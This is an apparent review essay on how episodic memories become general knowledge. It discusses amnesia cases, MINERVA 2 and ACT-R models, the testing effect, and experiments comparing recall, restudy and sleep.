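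Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, used no generated examples. After each new task, their network went through a sleep phase in which its input was noise that matched past images only in the average brightness of each pixel. A connection grew stronger when the sending neuron fired and then the receiving neuron fired, and weaker when the receiving neuron fired without the sending one. The table shows the network's accuracy on all ten classes after it had learned them two at a time.

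| Training | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| New classes only | 19% | 19% |
| New classes, then sleep | 48% | 45% |
| New classes mixed with 0.75% of the old data | 80% | 39% |
| Both the old data and sleep | 86% | 58% |
| All classes together | 98% | 72% |

Sleep recovered abilities that the network seemed to have lost, so some information about the old classes must have survived in its weights. But on digits, a tiny sample of real data helped far more than sleep alone. Likewise, the software agent's owners would do better to keep their six logs than to rely on the model to regenerate them. Using language models to write synthetic training text now extends the basic idea of generative replay to a larger scale, though repeated training on generated data can degrade a model.

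### Does the brain do this?

Almost any system that combines an incomplete record with expectations will make errors that lean towards the typical. *GENESIS* (2025) describes another generative model that reproduces such distortions, but it has a VAE in the hippocampus and does not yet simulate semanticisation. Spens and Burgess call their choice of a VAE illustrative and expect other generative networks to behave similarly. The distortions are therefore much stronger evidence for Bartlett's general idea than for the claim that replay trains a generative network in the neocortex.

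Recordings of replay bear on that claim more directly. *Reasoning with programs in replay* describes how a rat's hippocampus can replay a path through two adjoining parts of a maze that the rat explored separately. A brain that generates its replay could produce such a path, but the Hopfield network almost never does, because it returns stored events one at a time. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* goes further and proposes that the brain replays typical category members it has never encountered, since storing thousands of real examples would be impractical.

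The language-model version has a different problem. It learns by predicting what comes next, so it needs replay in the right order. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 neurons in 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In the evening, each person learned a story that linked 6 to 12 pictures. Some of the neurons were concept cells, which respond to one particular person or thing, whether shown as a picture or a written name. During deep sleep that night, the concept cells for the story became active together, especially during ripples, but not in the order of the story. The next morning, the patients still recalled 94 per cent of the items in the correct sequence.

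So people can remember the order of a story overnight even when the replay of these cells shows no sign of it. The electrodes reached only a few of the relevant neurons, and others may have carried the sequence. Niediek and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a rat on a new track may use one of the ready-made sequences Cheng described, whereas human concept cells already have their meanings before the story begins, so their existing order is unrelated to the plot. Their finding fits more easily with the 2024 model, which replays the contents of a scene and has no sequence to preserve.

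People with hippocampal damage show less boundary extension than healthy people. Spens and Burgess predict that they will also be less inclined to remember an object seen from an odd angle as if they had seen it from a normal one. Finding this would support the claim that the hippocampal formation helps to generate scenes, but it would not show that replay had trained the generator.

To test the training claim, an experimenter could teach animals a new regularity and then interrupt their ripples during sleep, as Girardeau and colleagues did. Suppose food is usually near the left wall of an arena but was in the middle on one memorable day. If replay trains a generative network, animals with normal sleep should increasingly search too far left when they try to return to that day's spot, and animals without ripples should drift less for the same amount of forgetting. If both groups drift equally,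 they may be working out the usual position from their stored memories when they search, without a trained generator.

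## Two views without transfer: facts learned directly, and facts computed at recall

In most of the accounts so far, the hippocampus stores an event first and the brain derives a general fact from it later. Two other views do not follow that order. In the first, people can learn facts directly, without keeping a lasting memory of the events. In the second, the brain need not store general facts, because it can compute them from stored events whenever someone asks.

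### The man who always takes the lift

Jon, who has had severe hippocampal damage since around birth, often visits a memory laboratory in London. He usually takes the lift up from the underground station. One day the lift was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps, but at the laboratory he said he had taken the lift. When the researchers asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, ask how Jon could have learned what he always does if he forgets each journey.

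Jon has developmental amnesia, a loss of memory for events that follows hippocampal damage early in life. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three cases in 1997, with brain injuries at birth, by the age of four and at age nine. All three patients had great trouble remembering everyday events, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average. In a later group of 18 patients, the average IQ was 95, but the average score on a memory scale was 61, compared with 108 for similar people without amnesia.

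These patients learn facts slowly but keep them. In one experiment, healthy participants needed three rounds of practice to recall a set of new facts reliably, while Jon could recall only half after six rounds. Twelve weeks after the first session, he recalled 17 per cent of its facts and 33 per cent of those from a second session, compared with 20 and 41 per cent for the others. The gap narrowed because the others had forgotten more, perhaps having relied at first on memories of the lesson, which then faded. However, a comparison with a single patient could easily miss a moderate difference.

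The type of practice also matters. Three patients who practised by answering open questions about a text learned only about 35 per cent of it. In a later, unpublished experiment, four patients watched videos of the same material and practised with multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, they could answer about 85 per cent of the questions without seeing the choices, but they still struggled when the researchers simply asked what they remembered.

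### Tulving's reversed order

Tulving had proposed an explanation before the 1997 cases appeared. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998), in *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, argue that information reaches episodic memory only "through" semantic memory. Most people assume the reverse, that an event enters episodic memory first and facts come out of it. But the museum-goer has to understand what a museum is, and that this one is shut, before she can store the visit as something that happened to her. Tulving called this the serial-parallel-independent model. The brain encodes information serially, with semantic memory first, stores it in both systems in parallel, and can later retrieve it from either one independently.

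On this model, damage to episodic memory can leave fact learning intact, but anyone who cannot learn new facts should also be unable to form new memories of events. The order of children's development fits the model. According to *When the brain, but not the person, remembers*, infants acquire a vast amount of knowledge in their first years, whereas memories of events in their own lives emerge between the ages of about three and seven.

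The model doesn't explain how many separate journeys add up to "always". A slow learner in the neocortex could combine them if each journey slightly changed its connections at the time. Jon's life would then supply the repeated and varied examples that replay supplies on the transfer view. Elward and Vargha-Khadem similarly propose that the neocortex learns the gist directly. The cases therefore cast doubt on the claim that facts have to pass through the hippocampus, but not on the claim that the neocortex learns gradually.

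### What the remaining hippocampus could do

Jon's hippocampus is damaged but not absent. Squire and Zola (1998), in *Episodic Memory, Semantic Memory, and Amnesia*, found no compelling evidence that amnesia affects memory for facts and events differently. They suggested that the 1997 patients had enough episodic memory left to learn facts slowly and with effort.

The sizes of the patients' hippocampi can be read either way. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reports that they were between 43 and 61 per cent of the normal volume. This could mean that plenty of tissue survived, but Gold and Squire had suggested that a loss of about 40 per cent of the volume means that nearly all the neurons have gone. A brain scan of Jon gives better support to Squire and Zola's reply. He remembers a few events from his life, and his hippocampus was more active when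 he thought about those than about events he merely knew had happened. His hippocampus therefore still has some function, although the scan does not show that it helps him learn facts.

Adults with amnesia do much worse. H.M. tried to learn eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy people took about seven rounds on average, but H.M. had learned none of the words when the researchers stopped after 20. They estimated that he would have needed 335. Another patient, E.P., had no detectable memory for new events and learned none of 40 three-word sentences. But H.M.'s surgeon had also removed cortex around the hippocampus, and Vargha-Khadem and colleagues think facts are learned in that cortex. P.S. is more informative because her injury, which happened when she was 40, damaged only the hippocampus. She knew old words well but was worse than other people at learning words and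 famous names that had appeared since her injury.

Perhaps a young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts in a way an adult brain cannot. Duff and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that researchers began by asking whether facts and events depend equally on the hippocampus, then gradually shifted to asking whether amnesic patients can learn any facts at all. After H.M.'s score of zero, any learning looked impressive. The tests were also unequal, since a vocabulary test covers words a patient has met for years, while a test of episodic memory usually covers a story she heard minutes ago. When researchers teach new facts in the laboratory, people with developmental amnesia are slow to learn them too.

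Even their established knowledge may be less complete than it appears. One patient listed as many features of a squid and other items as healthy people did, but fewer of those features concerned surroundings, such as living in the ocean. The comparison group was better educated on the whole, so the finding needs to be replicated. We can safely conclude that people can acquire a great deal of knowledge from events they can't recall, but it is much less certain whether they can do so at a normal rate without a hippocampus.

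### The rise and fall of fast mapping

In 2011 Sharon, Moscovitch and Gilboa reported that amnesic adults could learn some facts at a normal rate. They borrowed a method from research on young children, who often work out what a new word means by elimination. Participants saw a rare animal or fruit beside a familiar one and answered a yes-or-no question that used the unfamiliar thing's name, without being told to memorise the name. Later they heard or read the name and chose the matching picture from three. Four adults with hippocampal damage did as well as healthy people after ten minutes and after a week, but they did badly when they had deliberately tried to learn names. Two people with damage to the front (anterior) part of the temporal lobe did not benefit from the elimination method.

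This technique, called fast mapping, seemed to show that the neocortex could learn an arbitrary name in minutes without the hippocampus. *Not all declarative memories are created equal* (2015) supported this with brain scans of healthy adults, which suggested that new names learned by fast mapping go straight to the anterior temporal lobe.

Other laboratories could not reproduce the benefit in patients. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2018), in *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults*, describe two experiments by Smith and colleagues with seven patients, who did worse than healthy people with both methods. Cooper and colleagues' own three patients chose correctly 46 per cent of the time after fast mapping and 53 per cent after ordinary study, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Cooper and colleagues also point out that the hippocampus was no less active in the scans for names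 learned by fast mapping.

The original group repeated its result with three new patients, but the benefit vanished when the patients saw some of the same pictures with different names five minutes later. The group suggested that fast mapping is very sensitive to interference, so the studies that failed may have used too many words. That might explain the failures, but learning this fragile could hardly account for Jon's vocabulary. *EPS mid-career prize*, a later review of word learning, reports that adults with developmental amnesia get no benefit from fast mapping either. In *Response to commentaries on our review of Fast Mapping in adults* (2019), Cooper and colleagues wrote that most commentators on their review shared their doubts, though some remained convinced.

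### A general answer from particular traces

Another possible explanation for Jon's reply about the lift is that he had never stored "I always take the lift" and worked it out when the researchers asked. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Douglas Hintzman used a computer model called MINERVA 2 to show how a memory could do this. In the model, every experience leaves its own trace, even if it repeats an earlier one. In Nadel and Moscovitch's multiple trace theory, by contrast, the brain extracts a fact from overlapping traces and then stores it separately.

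A trace in MINERVA 2 is a list of features, each +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the feature is missing. A cue is a list of the same kind. The model compares the cue with every trace at once. If *Pⱼ* is feature *j* of the cue and *Tᵢⱼ* is the same feature of trace *i*, their similarity is

*Sᵢ* = Σ *Pⱼ* · *Tᵢⱼ* / *N*

where *N* is the number of features that are not 0 in at least one of the two, the cue or the trace. The model then cubes the similarity to get the trace's activation:

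*Aᵢ* = *Sᵢ*³

Because of the cube, a trace that is half as similar counts only an eighth as much. Finally, the model multiplies each trace by its activation and adds up the results, which gives an "echo" with a value for every feature:

*Cⱼ* = Σ *Aᵢ* · *Tᵢⱼ*

Suppose each of the museum-goer's visits leaves a trace with eight features. Four describe the content (the museum, Monday, the locked door) and four describe the context, such as whether the day was warm or cold. When a neighbour mentions the museum, the cue matches the four content features but leaves the context features at 0. After one visit, the similarity is 4/8, or 0.5, and the activation is 0.125. The echo returns all eight features at that strength, so she remembers the cold day as well as she remembers the closed museum.

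After six visits there are six traces with the same content, each with an activation of 0.125, so the content returns at 6 × 0.125 = 0.75. But the contexts differ. If each context feature had one value on four visits and the other value on two, two of the four matching traces are cancelled, and the context returns at only 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. The context was as strong as the content and is now a third as strong, although the model has not lost, moved or consolidated anything. If the contexts were random, their typical strength relative to the content would fall as one over the square root of the number of visits, to about a tenth after 100.

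A more specific cue can still retrieve the details. Suppose one visit was unusual in all four context features, four others were each unusual in a different one, and the sixth was unusual in none, so that each feature still splits four to two. If the cue includes three of the most unusual visit's context features, the echo supplies the fourth correctly at a strength of 0.51, with the content at 0.83. The same traces can produce a fact or an event, depending on the cue. This resembles the rats whose general fear became specific again when they returned to the original box and, loosely, a language model that retrieves stored records when it answers.

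MINERVA 2 can also simulate Jon's memory. If his traces hold the content of each journey but little of its context, the cue can't pick out today's climb. Dozens of traces of the lift then outweigh the one trace of the stairs, so the echo is "lift".

Other models merge repeated experiences instead. ACT-R, a widely used computer model of human thinking, keeps a single record of each distinct memory along with a list of the times it occurred. Stocco, Rice and colleagues (2023), in *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory*, give the record's strength at time *t* as

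*B* = log Σ (*t* − *tᵢ*)^(−*d*)

where *tᵢ* is the time of occurrence *i* and *d* is the rate of forgetting. If *d* is 0.5 and the museum visits were 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 days ago, the odds of needing the record are 3.6 times as high as after only the most recent visit. But this works only if all six visits count as the same memory. A cold visit and a warm one have different features, so something must first separate out what they share. Stocco and colleagues list the change from episodic to semantic memory as a gap in their framework.

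### Losing the concepts first

Semantic dementia is the hardest evidence for MINERVA 2 to explain. The disease destroys general knowledge, and its damage centres on the anterior temporal lobes. The loss is severe enough to appear in naming tests with only 28 pictures, whereas H.M. could name common objects normally. Duff and colleagues cite a study that found naming problems in people with hippocampal damage, but it used 1,458 pictures.

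If all knowledge came from one store of traces, damage should affect memories of events before facts. Destroying half the traces at random would, on average, halve the strength of "shut on Mondays", but the traces of five visits would have to be lost before it was as weak as a fact learned from one visit. The memory of a single event has only one trace, so it would be lost half the time. This pattern fits amnesia, in which people lose memories of events but keep many facts. Random damage to traces can't explain semantic dementia, in which people lose concepts while their memories of recent events are better preserved.

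A defender of the model could say that the disease destroys the features that traces are made of, so no trace can represent a zebra's stripes any more. That should also harm memory for events involving zebras, and *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* (Gentry and Buckner, 2024) notes that these patients do have some problems with episodic memory. Still, the features would then amount to a separate store of general knowledge, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. The disease is also hard to reconcile with Tulving's order, because if every event has to pass through semantic memory, people who are losing their concepts should find it hard to store new events.

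The model also doesn't explain how a single event could become a general memory over a month, because context fades in it only with repetition. If features were lost at random over that time, content would fade as much as context. But Krenz and colleagues' participants, who came to confuse pictures with similar meanings, seem to have lost some kinds of detail sooner than others.

### Two kinds of memory or one range?

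In 1972 Tulving wrote that little would be lost if the separation between episodic and semantic memory existed only in the theorist's mind. In 1998 he and Markowitsch listed 12 properties that the two share and nine that set episodic memory apart, including that only episodic memory is directed at the past. Gentry and Buckner think Tulving's earlier view was closer to the truth. They argue that the two kinds of memory blend into each other so thoroughly that any line between them is arbitrary.

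They give two reasons. First, if memories of events gradually become factual knowledge, many memories must be partway through the change, such as a memory of the family's holiday dinner that blends many years' dinners but still carries some feeling of having been there. Second, memories of events are built partly out of facts, since remembering a locked museum door draws on general knowledge of museums and doors. Tulving's own proposal that events enter memory through concepts strengthens the second argument.

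Two categories can be distinct even if there are borderline cases between them. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look almost identical, but biologists separate them because they develop differently and cannot interbreed. Gentry and Buckner therefore have to show that episodic and semantic memory overlap in their mechanisms as well as their contents. They propose that the hippocampus and the nearby entorhinal cortex have the general function of putting things in order, whether places on a map or events in time. They also distrust arguments from brain damage, because an injury that seems to remove only episodic memory may have blocked a route into both kinds of memory.

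That objection weakens the case from developmental amnesia, where tests of facts and events were never well matched. It is less convincing against developmental amnesia and semantic dementia together. The two conditions involve damage in different places and largely opposite losses, so some of the mechanisms are probably separate, even if neither condition affects only one kind of memory. In MINERVA 2, a single store can produce any mixture of facts and events, so the contents of memories can't show whether the mechanisms are separate.

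Brain imaging supports both sides. A meta-analysis that Elward and Vargha-Khadem cite linked people's memories of events in their lives to activity in the hippocampus, and facts about themselves to a network in the cortex that did not include it. Duff and colleagues emphasise that the networks for general knowledge and for events overlap considerably. Studies of patients test more directly which regions are necessary. In 2016 Grilli and Verfaellie asked adults with damage in and around the hippocampus to describe themselves. The patients gave as many facts like "I have a son" as other people did, but fewer like "I was in New York in September". A person can know both kinds of fact without reliving anything, but only the kind tied to a time and place seemed to need the damaged region.

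## Whether recalling an event is what turns it into knowledge

The museum-goer could have told the story of her first wet visit at six family dinners, or made six visits and thought about each one once afterwards. Either way, she would have recalled a locked museum door six times. But only the separate visits would vary in weather and company, which can show her which parts of the first visit were coincidence. If a burst pipe had closed the museum that first Monday, retelling the story might make her surer that it shuts on Mondays without giving her any more evidence that it does.

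In Hintzman's MINERVA 2, the locked door came back three times as strongly as the weather after six separate visits. If she instead made one visit and remembered it faithfully five more times, all six traces would include the same weather, and the door and the weather would come back equally strongly. If her five retellings mention only the museum, Monday and the locked door, those traces match the neighbour's cue exactly, so each has an activation of 1. The door then returns at 5 + 0.125 = 5.125 and the weather at 0.125, or 41 times weaker. Repeated recall can therefore make one event look like a fact, but only if people recall some parts of it more than others.

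### Recalling one event again and again

People usually retain material longer if they practise recalling it than if they study it again. Psychologists call this the testing effect. In 2006 Roediger and Karpicke compared students who had read a passage twice with students who had read it once and then recalled it. Those who had read it twice remembered more in an immediate test, but less after two days and after a week.

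A memory can last longer without becoming more general. In *Feature-specific reaction times reveal a semanticisation of memories over time*, Lifanov, Linde-Domingo and Wimber (2021) tested whether recall also changes what people remember. Participants learned 64 verbs, each paired with a picture of an object. Half of the pictures were photographs and half were drawings, and half of each kind showed living things. Then 49 people practised each pair six times. They saw the verb, recalled the picture and answered a question about it as fast as they could. Three times the question was about meaning (was the object living?) and three times it was about appearance (was it a photograph or a drawing?). Another 24 people answered the same questions while looking at the verb and the picture. Two days later, both groups answered from memory.

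| Group and day | Time to answer about appearance | Time to answer about meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall practice, first day | 1.95 s | 1.89 s |
| Restudy, first day (picture visible) | 1.13 s | 1.19 s |
| Recall practice, two days later | 2.63 s | 2.34 s |
| Restudy, two days later | 2.74 s | 2.66 s |

The recall group answered questions about meaning faster than questions about appearance, and the gap grew from 40 milliseconds at the end of the first day to 290 two days later. In the restudy group, the gap was only 83 milliseconds on the later day. Most of the difference between the groups came from the recall group's faster answers about meaning. The recall group was no slower to answer about appearance, so practice had not made them lose that detail. They could also write down the exact object for 25 per cent of the verbs, compared with 16 per cent in the restudy group.

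Lifanov and colleagues' explanation is that the hippocampus connects most directly to brain areas that represent meaning. Each act of recall therefore reaches a picture's meaning before its appearance, and may strengthen the meaning more. Unequal practice can't explain the result, since everyone answered the same number of questions of each kind.

But the restudy group did not answer from memory on the first day, so nobody knows how much their gap grew. In the recall group, the gap did not grow during practice, so recall alone was not enough and some time had to pass. Lifanov and colleagues also acknowledge that appearance may fade faster than meaning. Anyone who remembers a parrot can also work out from that memory that it was living, but not whether it was a drawing.

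Even without these problems, the experiment would not show a memory of an event becoming general knowledge. Someone who remembers that a certain verb was paired with a parrot is still remembering something that happened in a laboratory. The gap was larger for the pairs that people could later write down. Recall seems to have made the meaning of an event easier to access while preserving the memory of the event.

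Brain scans support the same conclusion. Ferreira, Charest and Wimber (2019), in *Retrieval aids the creation of a generalised memory trace*, showed people 128 scenes, each paired with an object from one of eight categories, such as fruits or musical instruments. The 22 people in the final analysis practised recalling half of the objects and restudied the other half, three times on the first day and once two days later. The researchers compared brain activity during practice with activity during the original study. They reasoned that recalling one fruit should produce activity increasingly like that for other fruits if memories were becoming more general, and less like the pattern specific to that fruit if memories were losing detail.

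Over the two days, recall strengthened the patterns for both individual objects and categories, mostly in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. The evidence was better for individual objects, because the effect in one region survived a statistical correction for searching the whole brain, while none of the category effects did. Neither kind of pattern changed within the first day. Participants also got some restudy of the objects in the recall group, because they saw all the correct pairs after each round.

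The preprint *Retrieval-mediated and sleep-based memory consolidation provoke different neural and behavioural markers* reports more direct evidence that recall can blur a memory. In each of four sessions, 30 people learned 104 pairs of objects and words, then spent two hours on recall practice, restudy, a nap or quiet rest. Recall practice made them better at recognising the old pairs but worse at rejecting pairs with a similar object, while the nap had neither effect. Krenz and colleagues found a comparable confusion between similar pictures after 28 days, so recall may blur memories in an afternoon when this would otherwise take weeks.

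### Stories that gain inferences and memories that gain detail

Pairs of words and pictures give people little chance to invent details, so Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, returned to Bartlett's "The War of the Ghosts". They played a recording of the story twice to 114 students, at nine in the morning or nine in the evening. Fifteen minutes later, half of the students wrote down what they could recall. All the students did this 12 hours later, after either a day awake or a night's sleep.

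The researchers divided the story into 42 statements. Among students who stayed awake, those who had practised recalled 1.3 more statements almost word for word than those who had not. They also made 1.3 more inferences, such as writing that a man got into a canoe when the story only implies it. Students who had slept without practising showed nearly the same increases over the group that did neither, 1.6 and 1.4. Combining sleep and practice helped no more than either alone. Practice also reduced outright inventions among students who stayed awake.

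The kinds of statements students produced did not change significantly between their first attempt and their second, so recall may not have turned the story into something closer to what they already knew. Students had probably made the inferences within 15 minutes, and writing them down helped to preserve them. No group heard the story again instead of recalling it, so some of the benefit may also have come from spending more time on the story.

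Repeated recall can also add detail. In *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition*, Nadel, Campbell and Ryan (2007) scanned the brains of 12 people aged 40 to 63 while they recalled 36 events from their own lives, all at least two years old. Before the scan, the participants had described 12 of the events once a week for a month, 12 only at the start of that month, and 12 only at the end, two days before the scan.

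The weekly descriptions became longer and more detailed over the first three sessions and then levelled off. They also became more consistent from week to week. First-time descriptions of events were no more detailed at the end of the month than at the start, so these changes did not come from people growing more comfortable with the interviewer.

In the scanner, the hippocampus was most active when people recalled events they had not described for a month, but those events also took longer to bring to mind. When Nadel and colleagues compared memories that took equally long to recall, which they could do for only six people, hippocampal activity was about the same for all three groups of memories. Several areas of the neocortex were more active for the events that people had recalled every week. Repeated recall was therefore associated with more activity in the neocortex, as the transfer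 view predicts, but not with the decrease in hippocampal activity that it also predicts.

Nobody could check whether the added details were true. The memories were also old, and people had probably told some of them many times before, so any fall in hippocampal activity might have happened years earlier. Still, the study shows that recalling an event repeatedly need not reduce the memory to its gist. The instructions may matter, because Nadel and colleagues asked for every detail each time, whereas people telling a story to friends care less about accuracy. But Nadel and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether this difference explains why some memories gain detail and others become distorted.

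Dewhurst, Conway and Brandt (2009), in *Tracking the R-to-K shift*, tested people's recognition of studied material after 5 minutes, 4 weeks, 8 weeks and 6 months. "Remember" answers fell from test to test and "know" answers rose. But everyone took all four tests, so the earlier tests, the passing of time, or both could have caused the shift.

### Remembering many similar events

Laboratory experiments rarely last long enough for someone to accumulate many similar experiences, so the American psychologist Marigold Linton studied her own life. For six years from 1972 she wrote down at least two events every day, more than 5,000 in all, and each month she tested herself on a random selection. Testing herself on an event made her less likely to forget it later, while experiencing similar events made her more likely to forget it. For example, she recorded posting the final draft of a statistics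 book to her publisher. Some years later, after she had sent several "final drafts", she could not tell which occasion the note described. The first meeting of a board in a distant city also stood out at first, but as she attended more meetings, she learned how they usually went and remembered less about any particular one.

This record comes from one person, and the tests also reminded her of the events because she had to read her notes. But the record is useful because she experienced both kinds of repetition. Going back to one event preserved her memory of it, while living through many similar events blurred her memories of them together.

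Nadel and colleagues describe a famous case of this blurring, the testimony of President Nixon's lawyer John Dean about conversations during the Watergate scandal. Dean testified at length and with great confidence. The psychologist Ulric Neisser analysed the testimony and found that Dean got most of the details wrong but was right about who knew what and who had done what. Neisser called this "repisodic" memory, because an apparent memory of one scene can represent a whole series of them.

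Education provides more systematic evidence. In *Changes in memory awareness during learning* (1997), Conway, Gardiner and colleagues studied first-year psychology students taking four lecture courses and three research methods courses. In multiple-choice exams, the students marked whether they remembered learning each answer, just knew it, found it familiar or were guessing. The best students remembered more answers than their classmates did on the lecture courses, but just knew more answers on the methods courses. When the researchers later retested students from one of the lecture courses, the best students' advantage had shifted to answers they just knew.

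Conway and colleagues took this as a sign that students first remember what they were taught and later form a schema. *Memory awareness and schematization* (2001) reports a follow-up that found the shift from remembering to knowing in a methods course but not in a lecture course. This difference fits the idea that variety matters, because students in a methods course probably meet the same ideas in one exercise after another. Neither study assigned some students to recall the material and others to reread it. The students attended classes, revised, did exercises and forgot things, and any of these could have produced the shift.

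*Similarity is Associated With Where Repeated Event Memories Fall* describes two recent surveys, one of 97 people and one of 419, in which each person recalled three kinds of event that had happened to them repeatedly. The more alike the occasions were, the more people said they relied on general knowledge to recall them. In the larger survey, they also said they relied less on any single occasion. MINERVA 2 would predict this, but the surveys depend on people's own judgements and can't show that similarity was the cause.

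Liu and Ranganath (2021), in *Resurrected memories*, found that recalling one event can make a related one harder or easier to recall, depending on how far apart the two occurred and how soon people are tested. Their participants learned two words for each picture of a scene, then practised recalling only one of them. This improved recall of the other word if they had learned both at nearly the same time. If they had learned the other word much earlier, practice lowered its recall from 80 to 69 per cent in a test ten minutes later, but raised it from 53 to 62 per cent in people tested a day later.

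Two further experiments kept the delay at 12 hours and varied whether people slept. In the first, practice lowered scores on related words from much earlier by 5 percentage points among people who stayed awake and raised them by 6 points among those who slept. A repeat with 200 students found the same pattern. For the museum-goer, whose visits were months apart, thinking about one visit might briefly suppress memory of the others, and sleep might be what links them.

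People may also draw the general lesson only when they need it. In *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization*, Banino, Koster and colleagues (2016) taught people overlapping pairs of objects. Someone who saw A with B and B with C could then infer that A goes with C. The overlap made people worse at remembering the individual pairs, yet those who made the best inferences also remembered the pairs best. This is easier to explain if people combine several memories while answering the question than if generalising replaces events with a rule.

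### Recall as a fast route to the neocortex

*Retrieval as a fast route to memory consolidation* (Antony, Ferreira and colleagues, 2017) gives the most developed argument that recall itself consolidates memories. It proposes that recall while awake does what replay does during sleep.

In their example, someone left her phone in a taxi, two weeks after taking another taxi because she had a heavy suitcase. The hippocampus stores the two events separately, but in the neocortex they share the concept of a taxi. When something reminds her of the lost phone, the hippocampus completes the memory and reactivates it in the neocortex. Recall is imprecise, so activity also spreads to the suitcase and to other knowledge, such as what she knows about phones. If these related memories become strongly active, their links with the recalled event are strengthened. Moderate activity weakens the links, and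 weak activity leaves them unchanged. Recall can therefore connect an event to existing knowledge and also separate it from competing memories. Reading about the lost phone again would activate mainly what was on the page, so it would do much less of either.

This could explain why the testing effect grows over days, when people presumably rely more on the neocortex. It could also explain why, in some experiments, sleep helps restudied material more than material that people have practised recalling, since recall would already have done some of the consolidation that otherwise happens during sleep.

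Other results fit the proposal less well. Ashton, Staresina and Cairney (2022), in *Sleep bolsters schematically incongruent memories*, taught 60 people to pair nouns with colours. Restudying a pair once helped more than recalling it once, both 12 and 24 hours later, although recall usually has the advantage by then. Sleep helped restudied pairs more than recalled ones after 24 hours, as the proposal predicts, but not clearly after 12. People got no feedback when they recalled a colour wrongly, which may have put recall at a disadvantage.

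Besides Tse's rats and the now doubtful work on fast mapping, Antony and colleagues cited a 2009 experiment by Lehmann and colleagues as evidence that repeated reactivation can make a memory independent of the hippocampus. But Lehmann's rats were trained repeatedly in the same place, so they had many similar events to learn from. The experiment is therefore little help in understanding what happens when an animal recalls one event many times.

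The proposal predicted that recall would increase activity in the prefrontal cortex and reduce it in the hippocampus more than restudy does. Ferreira and colleagues found the predicted prefrontal increase within one session. Hippocampal activity for recalled objects fell only between the two days, and the difference from restudied objects was not statistically clear.

Supporters also point to scans that show rapid changes in the neocortex. In 2018 Brodt and colleagues had people learn the positions of objects over several rounds of study and recall. About 90 minutes later, they found changes in the structure of the parietal cortex that lasted at least 12 hours. In *Rehearsal initiates systems memory consolidation, sleep makes it last*, Himmer, Schönauer and colleagues (2019) scanned people as they went over lists of words seven times. Slides by Schönauer (2021) describe the result as sleep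 keeping the hippocampus disengaged from a list people had already learned. Himmer and colleagues conclude that repetition starts systems consolidation and sleep makes the changes last.

Both experiments show that the neocortex can change quickly when people repeat material, but recall might not be the cause, because neither experiment compared recall with restudy. Repetition also doesn't always reduce activity in the hippocampus. *Effects of Repetition Learning on Associative Recognition Over Time* reports that the left hippocampus was more active when people recognised pairs they had learned six times than when they recognised pairs learned once.

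The computer model in *Pattern Association and Consolidation Emerges from Connectivity Properties between Cortex and Hippocampus* shows one way recall could build a direct link between a cue and its target in the neocortex. The cue and target first occur 120 milliseconds apart, too long for neurons in the neocortex to connect them directly. The hippocampus bridges the gap. With each recall the target arrives a little sooner, and once the delay drops below 70 milliseconds, the direct connections begin to strengthen. After about 200 repetitions, the neocortex can retrieve the target without the hippocampus in about 10 milliseconds. But the model has only learned to produce the same target from the same cue, so it has learned nothing general.

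### Cues, reconsolidation and forgetting

Other theories explain the benefits of recall without assuming that memories move to the neocortex. Someone trying to recall the verb paired with "parrot" may think of "pirate" along the way, which then becomes an extra cue. *The beneficial effect of testing* describes a scanning study by Wing and colleagues in which hippocampal activity during recall practice was higher for word pairs that people later remembered. One interpretation is that the hippocampus was strengthening old associations and forming new ones. On this account, people who practise recall remember more because they have more ways to reach the memory, and they may still depend on the hippocampus as much as before.

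A different theory starts from the finding that recalled memories can become unstable. Nader and colleagues trained rats to fear a sound, then reminded them of it. Rats that received a drug blocking the production of new proteins just after the reminder lost much of their fear. The researchers inferred that the reminder had made the memory unstable and that the brain needed new proteins to stabilise it again, a process called reconsolidation.

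Reconsolidation is hard to separate from the testing effect in people, because any reminder may also act as a test. *A reminder before extinction strengthens episodic memory via reconsolidation* reports two results that help separate the two. First, the reminder improved memory a day later but not immediately, whereas ordinary testing usually slows forgetting without making memory better than it was just after the test. Second, the reminder also improved memory for items that people had not been asked to recall. If reconsolidation occurs, it allows a memory to change but does not determine how, so it could add a true detail, store a false one or strengthen the gist.

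Perhaps the simplest explanation is that people forget the details they leave out when they retell an event. Someone who tells friends about a locked museum will mention the door every time but rarely the colour of the sky. They therefore get more practice at recalling the door, which may even weaken their memory of competing details. In the MINERVA 2 example, five retellings were enough to make a single visit look like a fact. This account would also explain why participants in Nadel and colleagues' study gained detail, since the interviewers kept asking for all of it. It needs no special process that extracts meaning, but it can't explain Lifanov and colleagues' result by itself.

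### What recall causes and what it accompanies

Controlled experiments comparing recall with restudy give good evidence that recall usually makes memories last longer, and some evidence that it speeds access to meaning. Evidence that recall changes where the brain stores a memory is much weaker, because the brain-scan studies that found the fastest changes did not separate recall from other kinds of repetition. When students shift from remembering to knowing, recall is only one of several possible causes.

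Jon's case suggests that deliberate recall is not necessary for general knowledge. Healthy people also keep many memories they have never tried to rehearse. *Replay-Based Consolidation* argues that deliberate recall alone can't explain which memories last, and that the brain also reactivates memories without our awareness.

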